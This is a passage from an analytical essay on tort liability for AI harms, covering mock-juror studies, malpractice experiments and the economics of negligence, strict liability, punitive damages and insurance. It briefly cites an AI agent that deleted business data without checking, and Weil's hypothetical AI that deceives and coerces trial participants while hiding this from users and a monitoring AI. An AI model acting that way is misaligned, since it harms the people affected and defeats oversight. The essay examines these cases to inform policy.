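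These results fit the verdict in *Benavides*, where the jury put most of the fault on the driver. They also suggest that a patient who could have checked a chatbot's answer may get less sympathy than the pedestrian in the judges' study, who had no part in operating the car.

### Blame for chatbots and agents

A vignette in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) resembles the recent incidents with software agents. A user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants blamed the AI system much more than the user, with average ratings of 78 and 45. But they rated only those two, so the study cannot show how much they would have blamed the developer, the party a victim would sue.

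Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to that blame when the law has no place for it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases:

- a fake kidnapping, in which a scammer used a cloned voice
- a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems
- an unpublished manuscript that an AI system leaked
- an AI agent that deleted business data

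The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They did so in nearly 40% of judgments about the leaked manuscript and the deleted data, but in about 10% of judgments about the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company none. Believing that AI systems can plan or feel was at most weakly associated with blaming them.

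When the AI system was removed, its share of fault often went to someone other than the company. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than before. Much of that increase occurred because the remaining shares had to add up to 100% again, but in 27% of these judgments the victim's or user's share rose by more than rescaling would explain. One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Without the AI system, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the company would owe $300,000 of a $1 million loss under the new figures, compared with $550,000 if it had taken over the AI system's share.

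The study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system included both times, so some of these changes may have occurred only because participants reconsidered their answers. Still, the results suggest that a plaintiff's lawyer who tells the jury that "the AI" poisoned her client may encourage jurors to blame something that cannot pay damages, when she needs them to blame the company's decision to release it without a checking model.

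The weight-loss case is the closest to the dosing example. A user got the plan from an AI system, which recommended seeing a doctor, and gave it to a friend with a history of kidney problems. On average, participants assigned 64% of the fault to the injured friend, and in one of the two groups that judged the case, 49 of 54 assigned the company none. However, the researchers had written the story so that the company did not contribute to the harm. The result shows that people will excuse a company on such facts, but it is weak evidence of how they would judge a trial in which the two sides dispute what the company could have done. One participant in effect began to argue for a reasonable alternative design, asking whether the company could have trained the system to ask about existing conditions, and then raised the company's share of the fault from zero to 10%.

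Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people adjust their findings to get the payout they want. In the last round, participants saw the payouts their percentages would produce, and some were told of a rule that could make one percentage point decide either whether the victim received anything or whether the company might have to pay the whole award. Only 10 of 258 judgments under such rules crossed the threshold, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One of the ten reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to receive compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. They conclude that legislators could make each careless user or deployer of generative AI liable for the whole loss without tempting many jurors to invent fault. Such a rule would help victims when blame shifts from the AI system to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves.

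### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

The best-replicated experiment in this field concerns a doctor's choice of dose. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told a representative sample of Americans about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams, or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023.

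| AI system's advice | Doctor's decision | Average rating, 2020 (1,356 people) | Average rating, 2023 (1,202 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Legal scholars had worried that doctors would face liability for following unusual AI advice. In both experiments, participants thought it at least as reasonable to follow such advice as to reject it and give the standard dose. The order of the four ratings was also the same both times, but the effects were much smaller in 2023, with the gap between the ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice falling from 1.9 points to 0.7. Participants were recruited through different survey companies, so this may not reflect a change in public opinion.

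Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctors were more lenient than the American public and, if anything, gave more weight to the AI system's advice.

These ratings all concern the doctor, but they suggest an argument against the developer. If people think a reasonable doctor may follow an AI system's advice to give five times the usual dose, they presumably expect that advice to be good. A patient could use that expectation in a claim under the consumer-expectations test. A developer might reply that the system in the vignette was approved by regulators and routinely used at a hospital, while most chatbots are neither.

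### Whether safety statistics change verdicts

Telling people how often an AI system errs can change their verdict. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes a study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants judged a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the system had found it. When both had missed it and participants were told how often the system's all-clear results were wrong, a third sided with the patient.

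Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", so evidence of its errors makes them more forgiving of doctors who disagree with it. This doesn't explain as well why error rates also helped a radiologist who had agreed with the system. If the rate was low, participants may have concluded that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see. Publishing an error rate might also protect the developer if it works by lowering expectations. If instead a low rate makes the missed bleed seem hard to see, it helps people who relied on the system but may not help the company that made it.

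Evidence of care also affected verdicts in a mock malpractice case that Penn State announced in March 2026. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI system flagged it, but only 53% faulted one who had read it twice. If jurors treat companies similarly, they would fault a developer less often for having installed a checking model, even in the cases the model missed. This is a guess, because jurors hold companies and doctors to different standards in many ways.

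A Korean experiment addresses residual errors more directly. In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2026) had 6,200 people each act as a judge in six traffic accident cases. The cases varied in whether the car drove itself, whether it avoided accidents better than a human driver or only as well, and whether it had the latest safety technology, such as an infrared camera. A court would consider the second detail under a reasonable-machine benchmark, and something close to the third under a risk-utility test. The trial ended in March 2026, and its public registration describes the design but gives no results.

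*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) provides the best evidence so far on unavoidable errors. In two studies, people assigned less blame for mistakes in harder situations, whether a person or a computer was driving. So they distinguish, at least roughly, between errors that are easy to avoid and errors that are not. But they blamed the automated car more than the human driver in both easier and harder situations, including some that might be harder for a computer than for a person.

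This suggests that errors no human would make could attract extra blame, because jurors may judge difficulty by what they would find difficult themselves. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) similarly proposes that people found human drivers' choices in accident dilemmas more acceptable than the same choices by automated cars because they could more easily imagine being the driver, who has to decide in a split second. Jurors may find it much harder to imagine being a chatbot that invents a drug. None of these experiments compared a strange error by a chatbot with an ordinary one that did the same harm, so the idea is plausible but untested.

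### What vignettes cannot show

Participants in these studies typically read a page or less and answer alone, whereas real jurors deliberate with one another, listen to opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and know that their verdict will cost someone money. Tobia and colleagues point out that their participants heard no experts for or against following AI advice. The studies also cannot show whether deliberation would correct a prejudice against machines or strengthen it.

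Instructions may not fully remove these effects. Nguyen and colleagues trained participants to ask whether each party had taken care, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the harm was foreseeable. More than a third still assigned legal fault to software. The judges in Rachlinski's study had legal training and professional experience, and they still favored human drivers. But they too decided on paper, without lawyers to point out that the two accidents were the same.

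Vignettes also present it as fact that the AI system gave bad advice and that the advice caused the injury. At trial, the plaintiff would have to prove both, and a patient suing over a wrong dose may spend most of her money doing so. The studies are therefore better evidence of how jurors would decide a clear case than of how often plaintiffs would win.

### What people expect and what they are entitled to expect

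A survey can show what people expect of a machine, but courts in California and the EU must also decide whether the law should protect that expectation. A widespread belief that AI never makes mistakes would therefore not be enough to make the developer liable for residual errors.

Some reasons for demanding more of machines deserve more legal weight than others. A court could reasonably raise the standard because a passenger in a driverless car cannot take over, or because a flaw in one copy of a model is in every copy. It has much less reason to raise the standard because drivers overestimate their own skill. The experiments mostly measure how much people demand of machines overall, without separating these reasons, so a lawyer who cites them to prove a legitimate expectation overstates their findings.

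Experiments of this kind would be more useful for judging a warning. Researchers could show some users a notice that the system can make mistakes, show others the measured error rate for questions about drug doses, and then ask both groups how often they expect a wrong answer. If people who saw the general notice still expected almost no errors, a developer could hardly rely on that notice as proof that users knew the risk.

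## Which liability rule gives developers reason to prevent catastrophes

Liability improves safety only if developers expect to pay for harm and therefore take precautions. For ordinary injuries like those in the dosing example, several rules give them enough reason to do so. Catastrophes are harder to deter because a developer that could not pay for the damage has far less to lose than its victims.

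### Care and activity when the developer can pay

The economist Steven Shavell did much to develop the standard economic model of accidents. In its simplest form, companies act in their own financial interest, courts make no mistakes, and every company can pay for the harm it causes. A company spends x on precautions, an accident then happens with probability p(x), and the accident causes harm h. The total expected cost to society is

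$$x + p(x)\,h$$

Reasonable care is the level of spending, x*, that minimizes this total. Under strict liability, the company pays the whole total, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, it pays only x* if it takes reasonable care, but the whole total if it spends less. Spending less never benefits it, because even the smallest total is more than x*. The two rules therefore lead to the same precautions.

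The dosing developer, for example, would install the checking model and leave out the further measure under either rule.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they encourage. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Every extra mile endangers pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the choice of route negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the view against the added risk, because he would pay for any accident.

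Strict liability can reduce the use of an AI system, but this helps only if people do not replace it with something more dangerous. In the dosing example, each answer costs 11 cents to check, and the remaining errors cause an average of 5 cents of harm. Suppose one more answer is worth 13 cents. A developer will supply it under negligence but not under strict liability, where the developer also pays for the harm. Withholding the answer leaves society 3 cents better off if the user goes without advice. If the user asks a human adviser instead, the expected harm is 50 cents.

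The same difficulty arises in economic models of robot accidents. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022) modeled a single seller of automated vehicles that sets prices and invests in safety over time. They found that stricter liability can slow the overall improvement in road safety, because fewer people buy the vehicles. Other economists have considered combining the rules, for example by having careless users bear the losses they cause and having the manufacturer pay for accidents in which nobody was careless. Users would then still have a reason to be careful, and the manufacturer a reason to look for ways to prevent the remaining errors.

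### When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

The standard model no longer holds when a possible harm exceeds what the defendant could pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer's AI model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But if the developer could pay only $50 billion, its own expected loss is at most $5 million a year.

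The developer could halve the chance of the disaster for $4 million a year, which would save society an average of $50 million a year. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected payments only from $5 million to $2.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer declines. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution expects to pay nothing, so it saves the full $5 million and complies.

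| Yearly cost of halving the chance | Yearly benefit to society | Choice under strict liability (saves the developer $2.5 million) | Choice under negligence (saves the developer $5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $50 million | Takes the precaution | Takes the precaution |
| $4 million | $50 million | Declines | Takes the precaution |
| $20 million | $50 million | Declines | Declines |

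Let p₀ be the chance of disaster without the precaution, p₁ the chance with it, and A the amount the developer can pay. The developer takes a precaution that costs c if

$$c < (p_0 - p_1)\,A \;\text{ under strict liability, and }\; c < p_0\,A \;\text{ under negligence.}$$

Negligence gives the stronger incentive because a developer that takes care also avoids liability for the risk that remains. But neither rule can make a developer spend more than p₀A, here $5 million, on a precaution, however much it would benefit everyone else.

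Negligence has this advantage only if a court would notice that the precaution was missing. If the developer thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that a court will miss the omission, its expected payments fall below $4 million and it leaves the precaution out. Hindsight can also weaken the incentive. If jurors would blame the developer after any disaster, whatever it had done, negligence works just like strict liability.

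Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to defend negligence. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the release with the smaller disaster, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves its chance of winning in court.

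His more detailed example concerns a possible harm of $200 billion and a developer with $5 billion in assets.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected payment if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
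| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, which costs it $60 million including expected damages. Ramakrishnan says negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes. That is right for the advanced regime, because if a court treats that regime as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for safety and expects to pay no damages.

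The comprehensive regime is best for society, but it costs twice what the developer would expect to pay in damages if it took no precautions. If courts require it, the developer will go back to the basic regime and accept the risk of a lawsuit. Requiring only the advanced regime could therefore lead to better precautions than requiring the comprehensive one.

These calculations leave out other motives. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that better testing might protect the company in court, but under strict liability they can't make that argument. Executives would also lose money and status if the company failed, even if the government rescued it. Other pressures encourage carelessness. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists the race for market share, the hope of a bailout and the overconfidence common in young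 industries.

A company that has already caused a ruinous disaster has even less to lose. Before the court rules, the company might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule reduces this danger somewhat, because the company might still win its case and would not want to look reckless in the meantime.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

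American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities they call abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a neighbor who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Both must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* explains that such activities remain seriously risky even when everyone is careful, and argues that advanced AI belongs among them. Renee Henson reaches a similar conclusion in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, partly because developers admit they do not know what their systems can do.

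The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities concerns the risk that remains after reasonable care, so it fits some AI systems much better than others. It would be odd to call the dosing system abnormally dangerous, because it injures people less often than human advisers do. A model that can design new pathogens fits that description better.

Ramakrishnan expects courts to resist even then. They have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to sellers such as gun dealers. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous, and the Second Restatement counts common usage as a factor against finding that it is. If many companies soon have models with dangerous abilities, building one may no longer be uncommon, and the doctrine would fit less well even though the danger would be no smaller.

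Courts would also have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code and one that can do so only in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to draw a line between them is to ask how much risk each creates and whether there is a good reason to release it, which courts already do in negligence cases.

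A legislature could simply choose a threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make developers strictly liable if their models cause any of these harms, in one event or over any 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

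It would cover only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Companies that only deploy such a model would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them pay damages it owes. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The bill would avoid most of the doctrinal obstacles, but it applies strict liability where the judgment-proof problem is worst, meaning where developers are least able to pay for the harm they cause. A developer with $50 billion can pay in full for a $5 billion disaster, so strict liability gives it the right incentive. For a $1 trillion disaster, it would pay only 5 cents for every dollar of harm. Victims would still benefit from not having to prove carelessness, but most of their losses would go unpaid.

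The 12-month rule could also count many ordinary errors together as a catastrophe. If every injury in the dosing example were serious, a system with the same error rate would reach 500 serious injuries after 2.5 billion questions in a year. With the checking model, reaching 500 would take 10 billion questions. Unless the full bill rules out this reading, a developer could face strict liability for a system's residual errors merely because so many people use it.

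### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil (2024), the leading advocate of strict liability for advanced AI, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the main problem is developers creating risks for other people without paying for them. Strict liability would make developers pay for harms they can afford. To address the judgment-proof problem, where a catastrophe costs more than the developer can pay, Weil would have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the harm could have been much worse.

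In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug has trouble recruiting volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its users and from another AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive another $20 million.

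Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* states that the goal is to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. The $2 billion award in the clinical trial does this only if every such deployment leads to a near miss and a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, developers would expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the cases that never reach court.

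With that correction, the approach could give the developer reason to take the $20 million precaution, which neither ordinary rule did. Suppose the developer with $50 billion has a near miss about once in ten years. Its catastrophic risk costs other people $100 million a year on average, so the right award for each near miss is $1 billion, which it can pay. Halving the risk would halve the award and save the developer an average of $50 million a year, more than the $20 million the precaution costs.

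But if the developer could prevent the near misses for $5 million a year without making the catastrophe any less likely, it would save $100 million a year in punitive damages and would then have no reason to buy the $20 million precaution. Weil concedes this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that preventing the smaller harm tends to reduce the larger one too. That would help if courts could measure the link, but they would have to infer it from a handful of failures.

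Existing law is another obstacle, as Weil acknowledges. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation. In the clinical trial, punitive damages would be 200 times compensation. Tesla is already arguing in *Benavides* that the Constitution limits its punitive damages to the amount of its compensatory damages. Weil says that state courts or legislatures could change the rules on malice, but they could not change the constitutional limit.

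If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and nobody can run enough tests to tell which figure is right. Weil replies that regulators and others trying to reduce AI risk also depend on such estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after a failure has revealed something about the system. The point about timing is fair, but a jury can't revise a bad estimate a year later, as a regulator can, and its decision may determine whether a company is ruined or barely affected.

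### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers would pay for all the harm their models do without receiving all the benefit. A model that teaches programming well might teach a thief enough to steal cryptocurrency, and one that makes email more efficient might let a criminal send malicious software to far more people. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay merely because its model was useful to the criminal, but a general rule of strict liability would require that.

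He applies the same argument to questions about medicine doses, which developers can train a model to answer more freely or more cautiously. A developer that has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself may make the model refuse much more often than is good for its users.

For example, suppose an answer earns the developer 3 cents, gives patients and their families another 20 cents of benefit, and causes 5 cents of expected harm. Society gains 18 cents from the answer, but under strict liability the developer would lose 2 cents, so it would refuse to answer. Under negligence, the developer can answer if a jury would consider the answer reasonable.

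Weil replies that an activity's benefits to other people do not justify letting it harm third parties without compensating them. The government should instead subsidize the kinds of AI that benefit the public, and Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. Shavell likewise argued in 2018 that strict liability combined with subsidies is better in principle than negligence. Weil adds that developers may be able to make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, in which case strict liability would mostly lead them to make safer systems.

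Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how the model responds to a particular question. A developer that receives $100 million a year still loses 2 cents on each dose answer. Only a payment of more than 2 cents per dose answer would change its decision, and no government could set such payments for everything a general-purpose model does. This argument is convincing for ordinary uses but matters less for catastrophic risk, where the precautions may be better security or slower release and may not affect most answers.

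Weil also claims that negligence cannot control the decision to engage in a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan again replies that the release itself can be careless. He accepts that courts defer to social norms about familiar activities such as driving, but he sees no norm that permits releasing a model likely to behave dangerously.

That reply works better for the decision to release a model than for the decision about how much to use it. If the developer in the example runs twice as many copies and the chance of disaster doubles, no single deployment may look careless. Under strict liability, the developer's expected payments would rise by only $5 million a year, while the expected harm would rise by $100 million. Strict liability therefore has a real advantage in controlling how much a model is used when the developer can pay for the harm, but only a small one for catastrophes.

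### Incentives to test and disclose

Ramakrishnan fears that liability discourages developers from studying and disclosing risks. This problem has a precedent in toxic chemicals, where a company may decide that testing is not in its interest. He thinks it could be worse in AI, because other dangerous industries have regulators that can require tests, and because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the most advanced models.

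Ramakrishnan gives two reasons to doubt that strict liability would solve this, even though a plaintiff would not need evidence of carelessness. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages. And because the plaintiff would only have to prove causation, any evidence that the model can cause harm would cost the company more.

He also considers a developer deciding whether to release its weights openly. Open release makes a cyberattack harder to trace to the model, so strict liability gives the developer an incentive to make the riskier choice. Under negligence, a jury could also find the open release careless, but that risk matters only if victims can trace the attack to the model or the court relaxes the rules on causation.

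Weil argues, by contrast, that strict liability encourages safety research. Negligence requires only well-established safety practices, he says, while a developer that pays for all the harm it causes will look for new ones. Suppose the dosing developer could spend $1 million a year to find and run a new filter that prevents three of the five residual injuries. The filter would save it $3 million in damages under strict liability but nothing under negligence, because no court would blame it for lacking a filter that nobody had invented.

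Each argument can be right about a different kind of research. A developer under strict liability has good reason to study harms that victims can already trace to it, since it will pay for them whether it understands them or not, but it has reason to avoid studying harms that victims could trace only through its research. Catastrophic risks may be among the latter, because Weil's punitive damages would require evidence like a memo estimating a 0.2% chance of disaster.

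Negligence cases can reveal how a company made its decisions, because plaintiffs have to investigate them. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the resulting harm to a company's reputation can deter it more than the damages do. But he would let a victim of a clear malfunction reach the jury without such an investigation, because he thinks it is unfair to make her pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else.

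He suggests that legislatures could penalize silence directly. A developer that loses a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or if it had not hired competent independent investigators to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired those investigators. This would make ignorance more expensive for developers and their directors, although a director's fortune would add little to the $50 billion available for a $1 trillion disaster.

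### Compensation funds and insurance

If lawsuits deal poorly with some AI injuries, a compensation fund could cover those injuries instead. Abraham and Rabin proposed such a system for highly automated vehicles in 2019. Manufacturers would pay into a fund that compensates people injured by these vehicles, regardless of whether anyone was careless or any car was defective. Ramakrishnan disputes Abraham and Rabin's doubts about trials over automated vehicles.

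A similar fund for the dosing system would pay all five patients still injured each year. Its effect on safety would depend on how developers' contributions were set. If contributions followed each system's injury record, the fund would work much like strict liability. If they followed market share, careful developers would pay for their rivals' errors. It would also be harder to decide whom to pay. A car crash is obvious, but a patient who follows a chatbot's advice may get worse for unrelated reasons.

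Abraham has since taken a more varied approach, arguing with Sharkey in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that the choice among negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation should depend on how AI is used and the type of harm. They also expect the availability of insurance to affect how much liability is reasonable.

Geistfeld argues that insurance costs weigh against broad strict liability, according to an article abstract published by Robinette, a law professor. Many injured people already have health insurance. If developers must also insure against the same injuries, customers pay twice, once for their own health insurance and again through higher prices. Strict liability could therefore leave people worse off even if it makes AI somewhat safer.

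Suppose health insurance already covers $600,000 of each $1 million injury in the dosing example. Making the developer pay for the five residual injuries would then add $3 million a year of duplicate coverage. It would not give the developer any more reason to install the checking model, because negligence already encourages that. The argument is strong for injuries like these but weaker for catastrophes, where the main purpose of liability is to prevent the harm rather than to decide whose insurer pays for it.

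Compulsory insurance could reduce the judgment-proof problem by increasing the amount at stake. Suppose the law required the developer to have $350 billion of insurance on top of its own $50 billion. Under strict liability, expected payments for the $1 trillion disaster would rise from $5 million to $40 million a year. Halving the risk would save $20 million a year, which is more than the cost of the $4 million precaution and equal to the cost of the $20 million one.

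This works only if the insurer knows about the precaution and reduces the premium for developers that take it. If the premium doesn't change, insurance gives the developer less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information. In other cases, insurers have inspected companies, paid for safety research and refused to cover companies that ignored their advice.

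Trout thinks insurance can improve safety most for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because companies already have commercial reasons to protect their customers. He would rather require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes than require many companies to insure against routine claims. He would like a single specialized insurer to provide the coverage, ideally one that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that exists only to cover its owner, because such an insurer would add little outside money or scrutiny.

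He also finds that insurance works best with strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce claims by helping a company look careful in court, while under strict liability it benefits only if there is less harm. When a developer cannot pay, negligence gives it more reason than strict liability does to take precautions that courts can identify. But if an insurer could cover the whole $1 trillion, strict liability would make precautions worth exactly as much to the developer and its insurer as to society, including precautions no court would have thought of.

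Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. This would make developers pay for risk from the first day and give cautious insurers a say in whether a model is deployed. But it may be impossible to buy enough insurance. Expected claims on the $350 billion policy are only $35 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay the full $350 billion at once.

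The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but they stress that it does not limit the damage an accident can do. They still see it as a model for encouraging AI developers to adopt strict safety standards and document their work, with a federal body certifying the results.

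A $50 billion cap would leave the developer in the example with the same weak incentive that bankruptcy does, which is one reason Weil opposes copying the Act. He also notes that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A cap makes sense for compensating victims when other rules provide the safety, but not as the only means of preventing disasters.

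### Rules that apply before an accident

A regulator can make a precaution a condition of operating. The developer would then compare the $20 million cost with the profits from its model rather than the $5 million it expects to pay in damages. This is the main advantage of regulation over any liability rule when a disaster would bankrupt the company.

But the regulator has to know what to require. Weil argues that agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules can spread established safety practices, but they do little to make companies discover new ones. He therefore wants to rely mainly on liability.

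In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks that dangerous abilities are emerging and that liability cannot be the main protection against them. The rules he considers essential would require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and would give independent experts or officials the power to check that they had done so, but would not prescribe particular safeguards. California and New York already require leading developers to disclose their safety protocols.

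This answers part of Weil's objection, since an inspector who doesn't know how to remove a danger can still see that nobody has tested for it. Deciding when the remaining risk is too high would still require the kind of estimate that juries and insurers find difficult.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) also identifies problems that liability does not solve. Punitive damages will not work if a catastrophe comes without smaller failures first. Safety research benefits competitors as well as the company that pays for it, so governments may need to fund it. A foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country may ignore a court's judgment, and a government agency that uses AI may be immune from suit or indifferent to damages.

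Competition creates another gap in liability. Suppose Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by taking less care and causes an accident. Weil does not think a court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that accident, and suggests that open release may need some direct regulation.

Regulation and liability can also interfere with each other. A developer that discovers the $20 million precaution has little reason to tell a regulator, which might require it, or to keep a record, which a plaintiff might use to prove that the company knew of the danger. A duty to report such findings would help only if the penalty for hiding them exceeded what the developer saved by doing so, and if the developer had to pay before a disaster bankrupted it.
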